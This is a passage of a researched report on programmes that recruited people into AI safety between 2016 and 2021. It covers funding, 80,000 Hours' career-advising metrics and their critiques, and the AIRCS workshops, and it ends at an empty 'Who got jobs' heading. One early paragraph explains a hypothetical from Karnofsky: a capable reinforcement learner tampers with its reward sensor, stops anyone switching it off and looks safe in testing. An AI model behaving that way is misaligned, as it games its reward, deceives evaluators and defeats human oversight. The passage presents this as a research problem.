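# Fellowships, workshops and career advising as routes into AI safety work, 2016–2021

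## The programmes, their funders and the shortage they were meant to fix

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. In 2016 very few people did this for a living. Between then and 2021, a few philanthropic funders paid for programmes to bring more people in. The four main ones were career advising by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours; AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four-day workshops; AI Safety Camp (the Camp), in which small teams of newcomers work on a research project; and the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship (the Fellowship), which paid PhD students in machine learning. Funders call this kind of spending capacity building. AI risk got little public attention during most of this period, which fell between the publicity of 2014–2015 and 2022–2023.

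### The field and its funders around 2016

The field was small but growing fast. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of budgets, put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Two groups accounted for nearly all of the 2014 figure: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme, but the best-known technical groups had only about a dozen safety researchers between them. MIRI, the largest, had seven research fellows at the end of that year. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the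 equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. Academics also worked on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, funded mostly by Elon Musk, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round.

The dollar figures warrant some caution because the industry numbers are based on conversations with researchers and a rough guess of $300,000 per person. Several people had also moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind or OpenAI, which raised the spending total without adding anyone to the field.

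Most of the work these people did was technical. Holden Karnofsky gave an example for non-technical readers in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post on why he wanted to fund the field. A reinforcement learning system learns to behave in whatever way brings it the most reward, and a system that plays Atari games does this by scoring well. A much more capable system, with access to the world outside the game, could get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then making sure that nobody switched the system off. Such a system might look perfectly safe in testing. The research problem is to design a learner that pursues the goal itself instead of the signal that stands for it. A smaller amount of work dealt with strategy and policy, including how governments, companies and researchers should act as powerful AI came closer.

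Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, the programmes' main funder, which has since taken the name Coefficient Giving. Its wealth came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, as Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) noted when Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. (That single grant comes close to the AI Impacts total for the whole field in 2016. There is no contradiction, because AI Impacts tried to count money when groups spent it, not when funders promised it.)

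The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics. Volunteers chose the grants, according to its managers in *Long-Term Future Fund ask us anything*. Asya Bergal, one of the fund's managers, and Nick Beckstead, one of its advisers, were also the Open Philanthropy staff who read applicants' statements for a later round of the Fellowship. The fund's managers have since decided to close it, and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

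Many of these people knew one another through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. 80,000 Hours came out of that movement and advises people on choosing a career. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran AIRCS jointly with MIRI, teaches reasoning skills.

### Why funders thought people were scarce

Effective altruism started with a question about donations, and many of its early members planned to earn a lot and give it away. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) called this emphasis one of the movement's more serious mistakes. It defined a cause as short of a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding that worker's salary in cash. Money can still buy talent under this definition, but slowly, through unusually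 high pay or years of training.

AI safety was one of its examples. The Future of Humanity Institute and a similar centre at Cambridge had just won large grants and might not find good enough researchers for all the posts. Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Other rich donors, including billionaires, wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. On this view, higher salaries would do little, because the skills take years to acquire and few people were interested.

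This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes largely from private conversations reported by an organisation that existed to redirect careers. 80,000 Hours also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that the research could make progress at all, so their first concern was a lack of results rather than a lack of applicants. In 2019 it added a warning that talk of "talent gaps" had confused people, and advised naming the specific skills a problem lacks. This matters for recruitment programmes because a field can badly need people who can lead a research group and have no use for another fifty beginners.

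Karnofsky saw little overlap between the people who worked at risk-focused organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream machine learning, and he wanted more people with that experience to think about risk. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years, so training people early seemed worthwhile even if the research they did in the meantime came to nothing. His list of things to fund included "pipeline building", with fellowships as the example. He also said that he saw few grants that were ready to make, and that senior staff time was scarcer at Open Philanthropy than money. These constraints gave Open Philanthropy another reason to fund the training of future grantees.

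Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of the area, made the clearest case for starting early in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He compared two possible worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives when hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about its dangers. In the other, a profession has existed for some time and its members have been criticising each other's work. He thought good outcomes were much likelier in the second. To build the technical research field, he thought an outside funder could pay for professors, students and workshops at once, since professors need students, students need professors willing to supervise the topic, and both need workshops where they can meet. For strategy and policy, he said Open Philanthropy did not know how to build the field or where to find the people.

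### The lesson from older fields

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, by Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2017), covers the history of four fields of research or practice (bioethics, geriatrics in the United States, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics) and four movements (environmentalism, animal advocacy, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement). His main finding was that most of the obvious methods of building a young field have been tried and often work. For an academic field, these methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

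Bioethics is the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and foundations paid for the first institutes. One of these, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they could turn to bioethicists. Muehlhauser guessed that $10–20 million of funding had played a major part in remaking medical ethics.

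The closest parallel to the AI safety programmes comes from the conservative legal movement. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, wanted lawyers to use economics, so he organised seminars lasting several weeks for law professors, training for judges, and a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts.

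Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew very little. Their early advocates courted the popular press before they had done much technical work, and they insulted established scientists in neighbouring fields, who responded by shutting them out. Muehlhauser was unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may not have been feasible. But their history fitted a worry Karnofsky already had, that publicity about AI risk would produce bad journalism and make machine learning researchers hostile. Both are reasons to recruit technical people quietly rather than campaign.

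Muehlhauser chose the eight cases because they resembled AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and because good sources existed, which favours fields that grew, since those tend to attract historians. He did not count failed attempts that used workshops and fellowships, so the cases don't show how often these methods work. He described everything except the bioethics study as quick and impressionistic, and wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement. Other causes of growth are also hard to separate out. Neoliberalism had the backing of businesses that stood to gain from it, and environmentalism grew mostly through a large number of small donors. Even on bioethics, he wrote only that the field would probably have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, and that this was hard to know for sure.

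The study is a decent reason to think that fellowships and workshops were sensible things to try. It can't show how many researchers a given sum would produce, or whether a four-day workshop has any effect that a five-year scholarship lacks. The idea of fellowships didn't come from the study, since Karnofsky already had "pipeline building" on his list in 2016, while the search for historical cases was still under way.

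### From an hour's advice to a doctorate

The programmes required very different amounts of time. Advising by 80,000 Hours took a few hours, AIRCS took four days, and the Camp involved weeks or months of work on a team project. The Fellowship supported students to the end of the fifth year of a PhD, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy chose its first seven fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants.

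Because of this ordering, the share of participants who end up in the field would probably rise from advising to the Fellowship even if none of the programmes changed anybody's plans. Someone who books a conversation about careers may only be curious, while a machine learning doctoral student who writes two pages on how their research bears on catastrophic risk, and is chosen over 170 other applicants, is already close to working in the field.

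### Two ways to count, twice over

Dewey liked field growth as a target partly because Open Philanthropy could measure it, whereas nobody can test which grants improved the long-term future. But a field may grow for reasons unrelated to any grant. 80,000 Hours had acknowledged in 2015 that results are harder to measure for people than for money, because careers are not standardised, while a funder can test a standard health programme in a randomised trial.

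Any figure for a programme's success therefore depends on how the evaluator defines success. The *gross count* is the number of participants who later work on AI safety, whatever the cause. The *counterfactual count* includes only those who would not have done so without the programme. Manne's 16 academics out of 33 fellows are a gross count, and some of them would surely have become academics anyway. An evaluator can look up the gross count but has to estimate the counterfactual count, for instance from participants' own guesses or from a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

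AI safety can be defined strictly or broadly. On the *strict* definition, a person counts if their main work aims at severe risks from advanced AI. The *broad* definition adds work on robustness (making systems behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (finding out how a trained model reaches its outputs), fairness and AI policy. The spending totals from AI Impacts come close to the strict definition, since they leave out people who work on verification or transparency for other reasons. For the Fellowship, Open Philanthropy suggested robustness and interpretability as topics, but warned that not all work on its suggested reliability topics would be relevant to keeping very capable systems under control. Two students could write almost the same robustness paper and only one might count under the strict definition, because it depends on the aim of their work.

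An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop. Five years later 12 of them work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, 18 do other work that the broad definition includes, and 70 do something else. Suppose also that we can see what would have happened without the workshop:

- Of the 12, six would be doing the same work, four would be doing ordinary robustness research and two would be writing business software.
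- Of the 18, 13 would be doing similar work and five would be writing business software.

| | Gross count | Counterfactual count |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | 12 | 6 |
| Broad definition | 30 | 7 |

The workshop's success rate is 30%, 12%, 7% or 6%, depending on which definition is used and whether the count is gross or counterfactual. Widening the definition more than doubles the gross count but adds only one person to the counterfactual count, because the four people who moved from ordinary robustness research to severe risks count as a gain only under the strict definition. If the workshop cost $600,000, that is $20,000 for each person in the largest count and $100,000 for each person in the smallest.

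The counterfactual count also ignores timing. If one of the 30 would have entered the field anyway, but three years later, the workshop gets no credit for the three extra years of work. In practice, the organisers also learn only about the people who reply to them. Suppose 60 of the 100 answer a follow-up survey, including 27 of the 30 in the broad field. The organisers can then truthfully report that 45% of respondents went on to work in AI safety, although only 30% of the full 100 did.

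## Career advising by 80,000 Hours

Besides advising, 80,000 Hours published articles, interviewed researchers on a podcast, kept a job board and did some headhunting for particular vacancies. None of these activities was only about AI. In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours listed the areas it was most focused on: AI, biological risks, research into which global problems matter most, the growth of effective altruism, and decision-making in institutions. Its records mix these areas together, so it's hard to tell how many people it sent into AI safety.

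### From reader to advised person

The 80,000 Hours website had 1.6 million visitors in 2018. Very few of them ever spoke to an adviser, and those who changed career had usually been reading for years. In the appendix to its review, 80,000 Hours estimated that people typically reported a change of plans about a year after joining the newsletter, and that staff recorded a major career move on average two years after that.

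In 2018, far more people wanted advice from 80,000 Hours than its advisers could see. The organisation closed applications at the start of the year and opened a waiting list, which 3,800 people joined by the year's end. Staff invited 2,098 of them to apply, and about 480 did. Staff placed roughly 77 of these applicants (16%) in a top group called "tier 1", based on how likely they were to enter a "priority path" (one of the careers 80,000 Hours most wanted people to pursue, such as technical AI safety research or AI policy), how much they cared about social impact, and how much an adviser could help them. A typical tier 1 applicant had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read about AI safety on the website and wanted to get into a relevant graduate programme.

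80,000 Hours could speak to only about 20% of applicants by 2020. Almost all of those it accepted were English speakers aged 20 to 35 who, in the staff's judgement, had at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path or something similar.

Advisers at 80,000 Hours helped people compare options, sometimes pointed out one they had missed, and introduced them to people already in the field. The organisation advised about 200 people in 2019 and expected to advise 200–300 in 2020. Advising each person took 3–4 hours of staff time, so the 2019 total was about 600–800 hours, less than the roughly 900 hours a year that one full-time adviser could spend on it.

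Advisers' time cost less than the work that supported it, which included finding applicants. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2018 that each extra adviser would eventually need more than one other person's work on the website, research, operations and management. The total came to roughly $350,000 a year to advise about 300 people, or a little under $1,200 each.

### How 80,000 Hours scored a change of career

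80,000 Hours measured its success in *plan changes*. A career change counted if the person said that they had shifted their plans because of 80,000 Hours and that they expected to do more good as a result. Staff learned of these changes through surveys on the website and by asking the people they had advised.

Staff then gave each change a rating of 1, 10, 100 or, very rarely, 1,000. The rating was supposed to reflect how much extra good would come from 80,000 Hours' contribution, compared with a world in which the organisation didn't exist. 80,000 Hours published no formula, but its description amounts to something like

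rating ≈ *g* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

where *g* is how much better the new career is than the one the person would otherwise have had, *p* is the chance that the change would not have happened without 80,000 Hours, and *r* is the chance that the person would have reached an equally good job later anyway. 80,000 Hours reported that its adjustments for *p* and *r* sometimes cut the value of a change by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less.

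| Rating | What it stood for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roughly the value of one more typical member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income | A student switches to a more useful degree subject |
| 10 | Roughly a 10% chance of a change worth 100, or a bigger change with weaker evidence that 80,000 Hours caused it | Someone starts graduate school aiming at AI safety |
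| 100 | A move into a promising post in a priority path, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours | Someone becomes an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI |

Staff checked changes with high ratings much more thoroughly than those with low ratings. For the largest changes, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study and usually asked relevant organisations and donors what the change was worth. If someone had moved into AI safety research, for example, staff would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess that person's potential. In 2018 staff skimmed the thousands of survey responses for possible 10s, then examined a random sample of the rest to estimate the number of 1s.

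Staff added up the ratings, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 made 21 "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". They stayed in touch with people and revised the ratings. Someone rated 1 in 2014 and 10 in 2015 added one point to the first year's total and nine to the second's, so a year's total reflects what staff learned that year and may have little to do with the work they did in it. By the end of 2018, staff had downgraded nine of the changes rated 10 and given negative ratings to five cases in which they thought their advice had reduced the good somebody did.

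Counterfactual credit of this kind doesn't add up properly across organisations. 80,000 Hours explained this with an invented case in which one group spends 49 hours helping Sally change career and another spends one hour. Each group can claim the whole change if she needed both, but neither can claim any of it if either would have been enough. 80,000 Hours knew this was unsatisfactory but had not found a better rule.

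### Cullen's move into AI policy

80,000 Hours gave Cullen, a law student at Harvard, as one example of a 100. Cullen was already interested in effective altruism but planned either to earn money in corporate law and give it away, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 Cullen applied for advice. The adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. This led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of 2018 Cullen was working there part time and intended to join OpenAI after graduating.

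Anyone could check most of this, but the size of the gain, *g*, is a matter of opinion. People in the field had told 80,000 Hours that Cullen was one of the most promising young researchers in long-term AI policy. Estimating *p* and *r* also requires judging what Cullen would have done without the advising. 80,000 Hours and Cullen both thought it quite unlikely that Cullen would have been on this path otherwise. But Cullen already knew about effective altruism, a movement in which many people talked about AI, so a friend might have made the same suggestion a year later.

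80,000 Hours didn't publish its probabilities for Cullen, so these numbers are invented. Suppose his new career is worth 200 points more than corporate law. If *p* is 90% and *r* is 20%, the career change is worth 200 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 144 points, and staff would rate it 100. If *p* is 40% and *r* is 70%, the same career change is worth 200 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 24 points, and staff would rate it 10.

The method included career changes that 80,000 Hours had sped up, which a counterfactual count would leave out. Michael Page, a former lawyer who later advised OpenAI on policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work two years sooner than he would have entered it otherwise.

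### The December 2018 review

These are the figures that 80,000 Hours published for all causes and all its programmes together, with the point totals from 80,000 Hours in the appendix:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 653 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
| Rated 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| Rated 100 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Rated 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Points recorded | 1,084 | 2,211 | 1,713 | 5,981 |

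(The rows overlap, since a person who moved from 10 to 100 appears in both. That is one reason why the points come to less than a simple sum of the ratings.)

80,000 Hours had recorded more than 130 career plan changes rated 10 and was confident that it could produce them reliably. During 2018 it shifted its focus to changes rated 100, which it considered about ten times as valuable. It had recorded only ten of these before then, and it recorded another ten that year. It estimated that about half of the new changes came from the kind of articles and advice it could keep offering, rather than from personal contact with the founders. The new changes also mostly reflected work from earlier years, so they are weak evidence of how well the programmes were running in 2018.

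Even so, the total fell by almost 500 points, mainly because staff had given one person a rating of 1,000 in 2017 and gave no such rating in 2018. Without that person, the total grew by about 30%. An adviser was also unexpectedly away for more than six months, which 80,000 Hours thought had reduced the total by 100–300 points. Staff counted fewer changes rated 1 because they had stopped looking for them so hard. The drop from 50 to 38 in changes rated 10 was harder to explain. Stricter rating had probably lowered the count by around 20%, but 80,000 Hours admitted that its advice might also have become less effective.

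One person can change the metric by half of a year's total, so it is not much use for comparing one year with another, though it may work better over a longer period. 80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million and 27 staff-years since it began, and it estimated that each 100 points had taken $45,000 and 0.45 staff-years. However, dividing $3.2 million by the 5,981 points gives about $54,000 per 100. The $45,000 figure seems to come from a second set of weights, which 80,000 Hours thought more accurate and which counted a rating of 100 as 150 points and the rating of 1,000 as 2,000.

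Donors and researchers whom 80,000 Hours consulted typically thought that getting someone into one of these top jobs several years sooner was worth $1–3 million in donations, which would make the organisation very good value for money. 80,000 Hours warned readers that there were significant reasons to think this method overstated its impact.

### How much of this was AI safety, and how much was advising

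80,000 Hours charted its top plan changes by career path, but gave no total for AI safety in the text of either document. It said that changes into technical AI research had declined because it had raised its standard for recommending that career. The next best evidence is its 2018 case studies, in which four of the seven people described had moved into AI work: Cullen, Page, a philosopher of physics who took up AI governance, and a theoretical physicist who took up technical safety. 80,000 Hours chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the overall share.

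The physicist, Zac Kenton, also shows why it is difficult to separate the effect of advising from the effects of the website and the community. He came across effective altruism through the online career guide, joined the community and decided to switch to AI safety before his advising session. An adviser put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning, and he then got a postdoctoral post at Oxford.

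80,000 Hours did ask people which factor had mattered most. The table gives their answers, again for all causes together.

| Most important factor | Rated 10, 2017 | Rated 10, 2018 | Rated 100, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online research | 16 | 21 | 2 |
| One-on-one advising | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| Talking to someone in the community | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Talking informally to staff | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Job board | 0 | 1 | 0 |
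| Other (events, an online decision tool) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Over two years, 31 reports of substantial changes named advising as the main factor. That is a rough ceiling on the number of recorded moves into AI safety for which advising was the main influence, and all 31 people are unlikely to have entered the field, given the other cause areas. Later follow-up could add to this number, as some people take years to act on advice. The podcast doesn't appear as a separate answer, and 80,000 Hours first saw readers mention it in the November 2018 survey.

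The appendix also gives points per hour of advising. By the end of 2018, people advised in 2014–2016 had produced 1.0 point per hour, those advised in the second half of 2017 had produced 0.7, and those advised in 2018 had produced 0.3. The later groups had had less time to change jobs, and when 80,000 Hours compared groups after equal intervals, it found no clear trend. A more serious problem is that staff credited advising with every change that it had partly caused or that they had merely learned about through it. They suggested dividing the figures by two or three to get the effect of advising alone.

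80,000 Hours has used much looser counts in public. *Open position*, a later advertisement for an adviser, says that more than 3,000 people had told 80,000 Hours that they had significantly changed their plans because of its work. In its 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours as the biggest influence on their careers among organisations and resources connected with effective altruism. But it had recruited respondents through its own newsletter, podcast and website, and had emailed people whose plan changes it had already recorded. In the same survey, 59% included AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, ahead of climate change at 49%, though many people who hold this opinion work on something else.

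### "Overly credulous"

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funded 80,000 Hours, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the organisation's 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some of them gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the recorded changes by a factor of two. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, describes this as the most important mistake the organisation discovered in 2019.

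When 80,000 Hours reviewed its records, five changes it had rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It concluded that it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to change the direction of someone's career. The error was worst for people who already had ties to effective altruism, because that community often helps people change career without 80,000 Hours. The problem probably affects a large share of its users, because 61% of respondents to the 2022 survey had heard of effective altruism before they found 80,000 Hours.

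Staff had also misjudged the value of speed. If an adviser gets someone into AI safety two years early, that person loses whatever they would have learned in two more years elsewhere, and the old ratings didn't properly account for this. Few donors had found the points useful.

Cotra's factor-of-two correction does not overturn the cost-effectiveness case, because it raises the cost of 100 points only to around $100,000, still far below the $1–3 million valuations. Those valuations are the weaker part of the argument, and her correction does not address them. Like the original ratings, her estimate depends on what people say they would have done otherwise, but it improves on the ratings because someone outside the organisation asked the questions, and they were more searching.

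During 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced the points with two new systems, which took about one full-time person for the year. One used explicit criteria so that different staff would rate a case in the same way, and the other involved investigating the top plan changes in depth. 80,000 Hours (2020) announced the annual review containing the results, which it released after hearing from some of its largest donors. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, still gave growth in the number of plan changes as the goal for 2020.

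*80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, a forum post about that review, reports that on a newer measure, advising produced 10.5 units of impact per staff-year in 2017, 3.6 in 2018 and 4.0 in 2019. 80,000 Hours suggested several possible reasons for the higher 2017 figure. Its website had grown quickly and might have reached an untapped audience, and McIntyre, who did most of the advising that year, may have been unusually good at it. Advisers had also pushed AI safety harder than in other years, which might have produced more plan changes, but 80,000 Hours thought it had probably pushed some people too hard.

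### Too much AI

Some people advised in 2017 were following advice that soon went out of date. In early 2018 several leading AI safety researchers told 80,000 Hours staff that anyone aiming for technical research should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours chose the top ten as the standard for its website, but was too unsure to tell people following the older, less strict advice to change course. It was somewhat reassured that a machine learning degree is also good preparation for AI policy or a well-paid engineering job.

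Other critics objected to the emphasis on AI safety itself. A November 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused 80,000 Hours of having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". The organisation replied that only two of its nine priority paths were directly about AI safety. Brenton Mayer, a staff member, then informally polled several people closely involved in effective altruism and compared their answers with his colleagues' real views. Respondents thought that the staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as they actually did. 80,000 Hours accepted that it had given the wrong impression between about 2017 and 2019. It published broader lists of problems and careers, but avoided a blunt correction because an earlier one, about earning to give, had gone too far.

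A former organiser of local groups raised a different objection in the comments on a 2020 post by 80,000 Hours about what it did and did not offer. Many people first learned of effective altruism through the website, and some arrived expecting general career advice and found an organisation with firm views about the best causes. The organiser thought that advisers could hold such views and still give impartial help, as civil servants do for ministers. 80,000 Hours replied that a person can do far more good in some causes than in others, so treating them equally would help fewer people, and that hiding its ranking would be dishonest. It also had only about 14 staff to cover six priority areas. It preferred that people who prioritised global poverty or animal welfare run advice services for those causes.

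The disagreement depends on how much causes differ, which neither side tried to settle there. For someone who cares only about the number of people in AI safety, the emphasis was an advantage as long as it didn't drive away people who might have become interested later.

### Demoralised readers

Several readers reported that the website left them feeling hopeless because it praised jobs that hardly anyone could get. 80,000 Hours called any such effect deeply regrettable. It pointed out that its survey respondents overwhelmingly found its material motivating, even though it had also asked for negative feedback, and about 80% of the people it advised in 2018 said they would recommend the service.

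This reply leaves out discouraged readers, who stop reading and so don't fill in surveys. 80,000 Hours made a similar point about its effects in general, saying that it could easily count the people its articles attracted but not the people they put off. It also rejected most people who applied for advice. Some people had a worse experience than rejection. Around 200 people filled in a form for specialist advice on careers related to China, and some of them probably thought they were applying to the main advising programme. 80,000 Hours later discovered that nobody had a policy of replying to those the specialist chose not to see.

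80,000 Hours decided to keep its narrow audience and to be clearer about whom the advice was for. It also argued that people exaggerated how exclusive its recommendations were. Its AI policy path, for example, included junior jobs in government and politics, which many people get without a degree from a famous university. That was a fair point about policy, but it did little for someone who wanted to do technical safety research and had read that they needed to be good enough for a top-ten doctoral programme.

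### The 2025 decision to focus on AI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its active effort into helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. This was close to the focus that its critics had accused it of having in 2019. AI had been at the top of its list of problems since 2016, but its view of the timing had changed. It now thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, and it wanted to get people into the field before governments had settled the laws and norms.

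The podcast and articles needed to change the most. 80,000 Hours planned to keep its old material online but write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI. It would still list jobs unrelated to AGI on its job board, but with stricter standards for including them, and it would do more headhunting. Advising needed to change less because the advisers already prioritized people interested in AI risk.

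One commenter supported the new work but wanted 80,000 Hours to do it under another name. She argued that the existing organisation had built up trust and search rankings over thirteen years, and that smaller groups couldn't quickly replace it as a way into effective altruism. She also thought that if AGI was five years away, the world would need experts working on biosecurity and nuclear weapons, whether or not they accepted that forecast. 80,000 Hours replied that work on those risks still counted where it was relevant to AI. It said a separate website remained possible, but its existing site did not convey how urgent its staff thought the problem was, and they wanted to be honest about that.

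## AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

MIRI and CFAR ran the AIRCS workshops from February 2018 until early 2020. Each workshop brought a small group of programmers and mathematicians together for four days with people who already worked on AI risk. MIRI also used the workshops to recruit staff, which makes their results easier to count than those of career advising. However, some participants had applied for jobs at MIRI before they came, so the results include people who were already trying to enter the field.

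### The 2016 trial

In September 2016, CFAR adapted one of its general-purpose workshops for machine learning students and called it "CFAR for ML". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, described a $111,757 grant from the Future of Life Institute for the project, to train 45 of the most promising AI students and postdocs and stay in touch with them afterwards. CFAR argued that even very intelligent people have biases that distort their judgement about AI, and that practice in overcoming these biases had been crucial to the field's leaders.

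Staff ran most of a standard workshop and added a day of discussion about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Anna Salamon, the CFAR co-founder who received the grant, later called it a one-off experiment. She said AIRCS groups were smaller, with about 15 people instead of 23. She seems to have meant that the 2016 group had 23 people, which would be about half as many as CFAR had planned to train.

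### Sixteen workshops in two years

The series began as "Rationality and AI Risk for Programmers", and CFAR's *May Newsletter* reported two workshops under that name in the first months of 2018. CFAR had just bought a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from MIRI's office in Berkeley, using an $800,000 grant for the down payment. It expected to save $315,000 a year by no longer renting venues. The house became the AIRCS venue, but CFAR didn't plan to use it until that summer, so the first two workshops must have been held elsewhere.

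Salamon put the rate at about nine workshops a year, which at 15 people each comes to about 270 places in the first two years. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists eight workshops in 2018, and MIRI (2019) gave the same number for 2019, so 240 places is a better estimate. The group size is also approximate. In his account of the workshop he attended, Arthur Milchior remembered about 20 people, and 16 workshops of that size would have had 320 places.

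Fewer different people than that attended, because some came more than once. One of the events in summer 2019 was for people who had already been to a workshop. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined MIRI in late 2018, thought he had been to eight or ten, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with other programmers. If the organisers counted repeat attendees like him each time, a reasonable guess is that a little over 200 different people attended.

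AIRCS took up a disproportionately large share of CFAR's time for its number of participants. According to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), AIRCS had used about a third of staff time since 2018, while the total number of workshop days stayed roughly constant, so CFAR must have cut back on other workshops.

### Finding programmers

MIRI started new lines of research in 2017 that required a lot of software, and it wanted to hire about ten researchers and engineers within two years. In summer 2018, it described AIRCS as a series of invite-only workshops aimed at possible future employees with strong engineering backgrounds (MIRI 2018). Anyone else who was interested could email Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who helped with recruiting.

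MIRI (2018) told its donors that applicants for these jobs needed to be about as good as a top Google programmer but didn't need a PhD, a machine learning background or research experience. AIRCS was a way in for good programmers who fell short of 80,000 Hours' top-ten standard for doctoral programmes, or who didn't want to spend five years on a doctorate.

MIRI later took applications through a web page, and staff talked to applicants about their interests. It especially sought functional programmers, who build software out of functions in the mathematical sense, because it thought their style of thinking suited the subject. Much of MIRI's code was in Haskell, a functional language, and Kmett's contacts among Haskell programmers helped with recruitment. Not everyone invited was a computer scientist. The president of Effective Altruism France, who had a PhD in economics, told Milchior that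 she had been invited.

According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the workshop was free, including flights from anywhere in the world. MIRI and CFAR also ran a summer fellows programme, lasting two weeks or more, for people more interested in mathematics. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) says that the summer programme differed from AIRCS in taking place once a year and including several days of research with MIRI staff. The summer programme had more than 170 applicants for 30 places in 2018, but MIRI gave no such figure for AIRCS.

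### Four days in Bodega Bay

Milchior's account is the most detailed. Sessions lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks. Staff split the participants into two, three or four groups and repeated each session until everyone had attended it, so people could argue with the speaker instead of sitting through a lecture. Participants also went on walks, played games and talked one-to-one with staff.

Many sessions taught CFAR's reasoning techniques. In "double crux", for example, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Participants practised on a problem of their own, which could be about AI or their personal life. Milchior picked a personal one because he had no idea how to start on AI. He found that the instructors usually ran out of time before helping everyone.

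The workshop also included "circling", a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling and thinking at that moment. Participants did this in small groups on the first two days and all together on the third. One participant objected that they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

Shlegeris led a session on forecasting. He estimated the computation done by living brains, multiplying the number of neurons by their firing rate and by the number of animals, and compared it with the speed and memory of the world's computers. On these figures, a present-day supercomputer should be able to simulate a human being, and a future one the whole evolution of life. Nobody had done anything close to this, so he asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Milchior replied that the simulation would also need to include the animals' surroundings and their effects on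 one another. He did not raise his more basic objection, which was that fast hardware is no use until somebody works out what program to run on it.

In another session, Salamon asked people to list reasons why thinking about AI risk could be a bad idea. They suggested that it might bring dangerous AI closer and that some people would panic and be unable to do anything. Salamon usually avoided going into detail about AI risk with people who hadn't asked, because she thought they coped better with a difficult subject at their own pace. She also disliked describing AIRCS as outreach or as a way to cause career changes, although she believed it did cause them. For her, the main purpose was to help people make sense of AI risk alongside researchers who were doing the same.

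### Who got jobs

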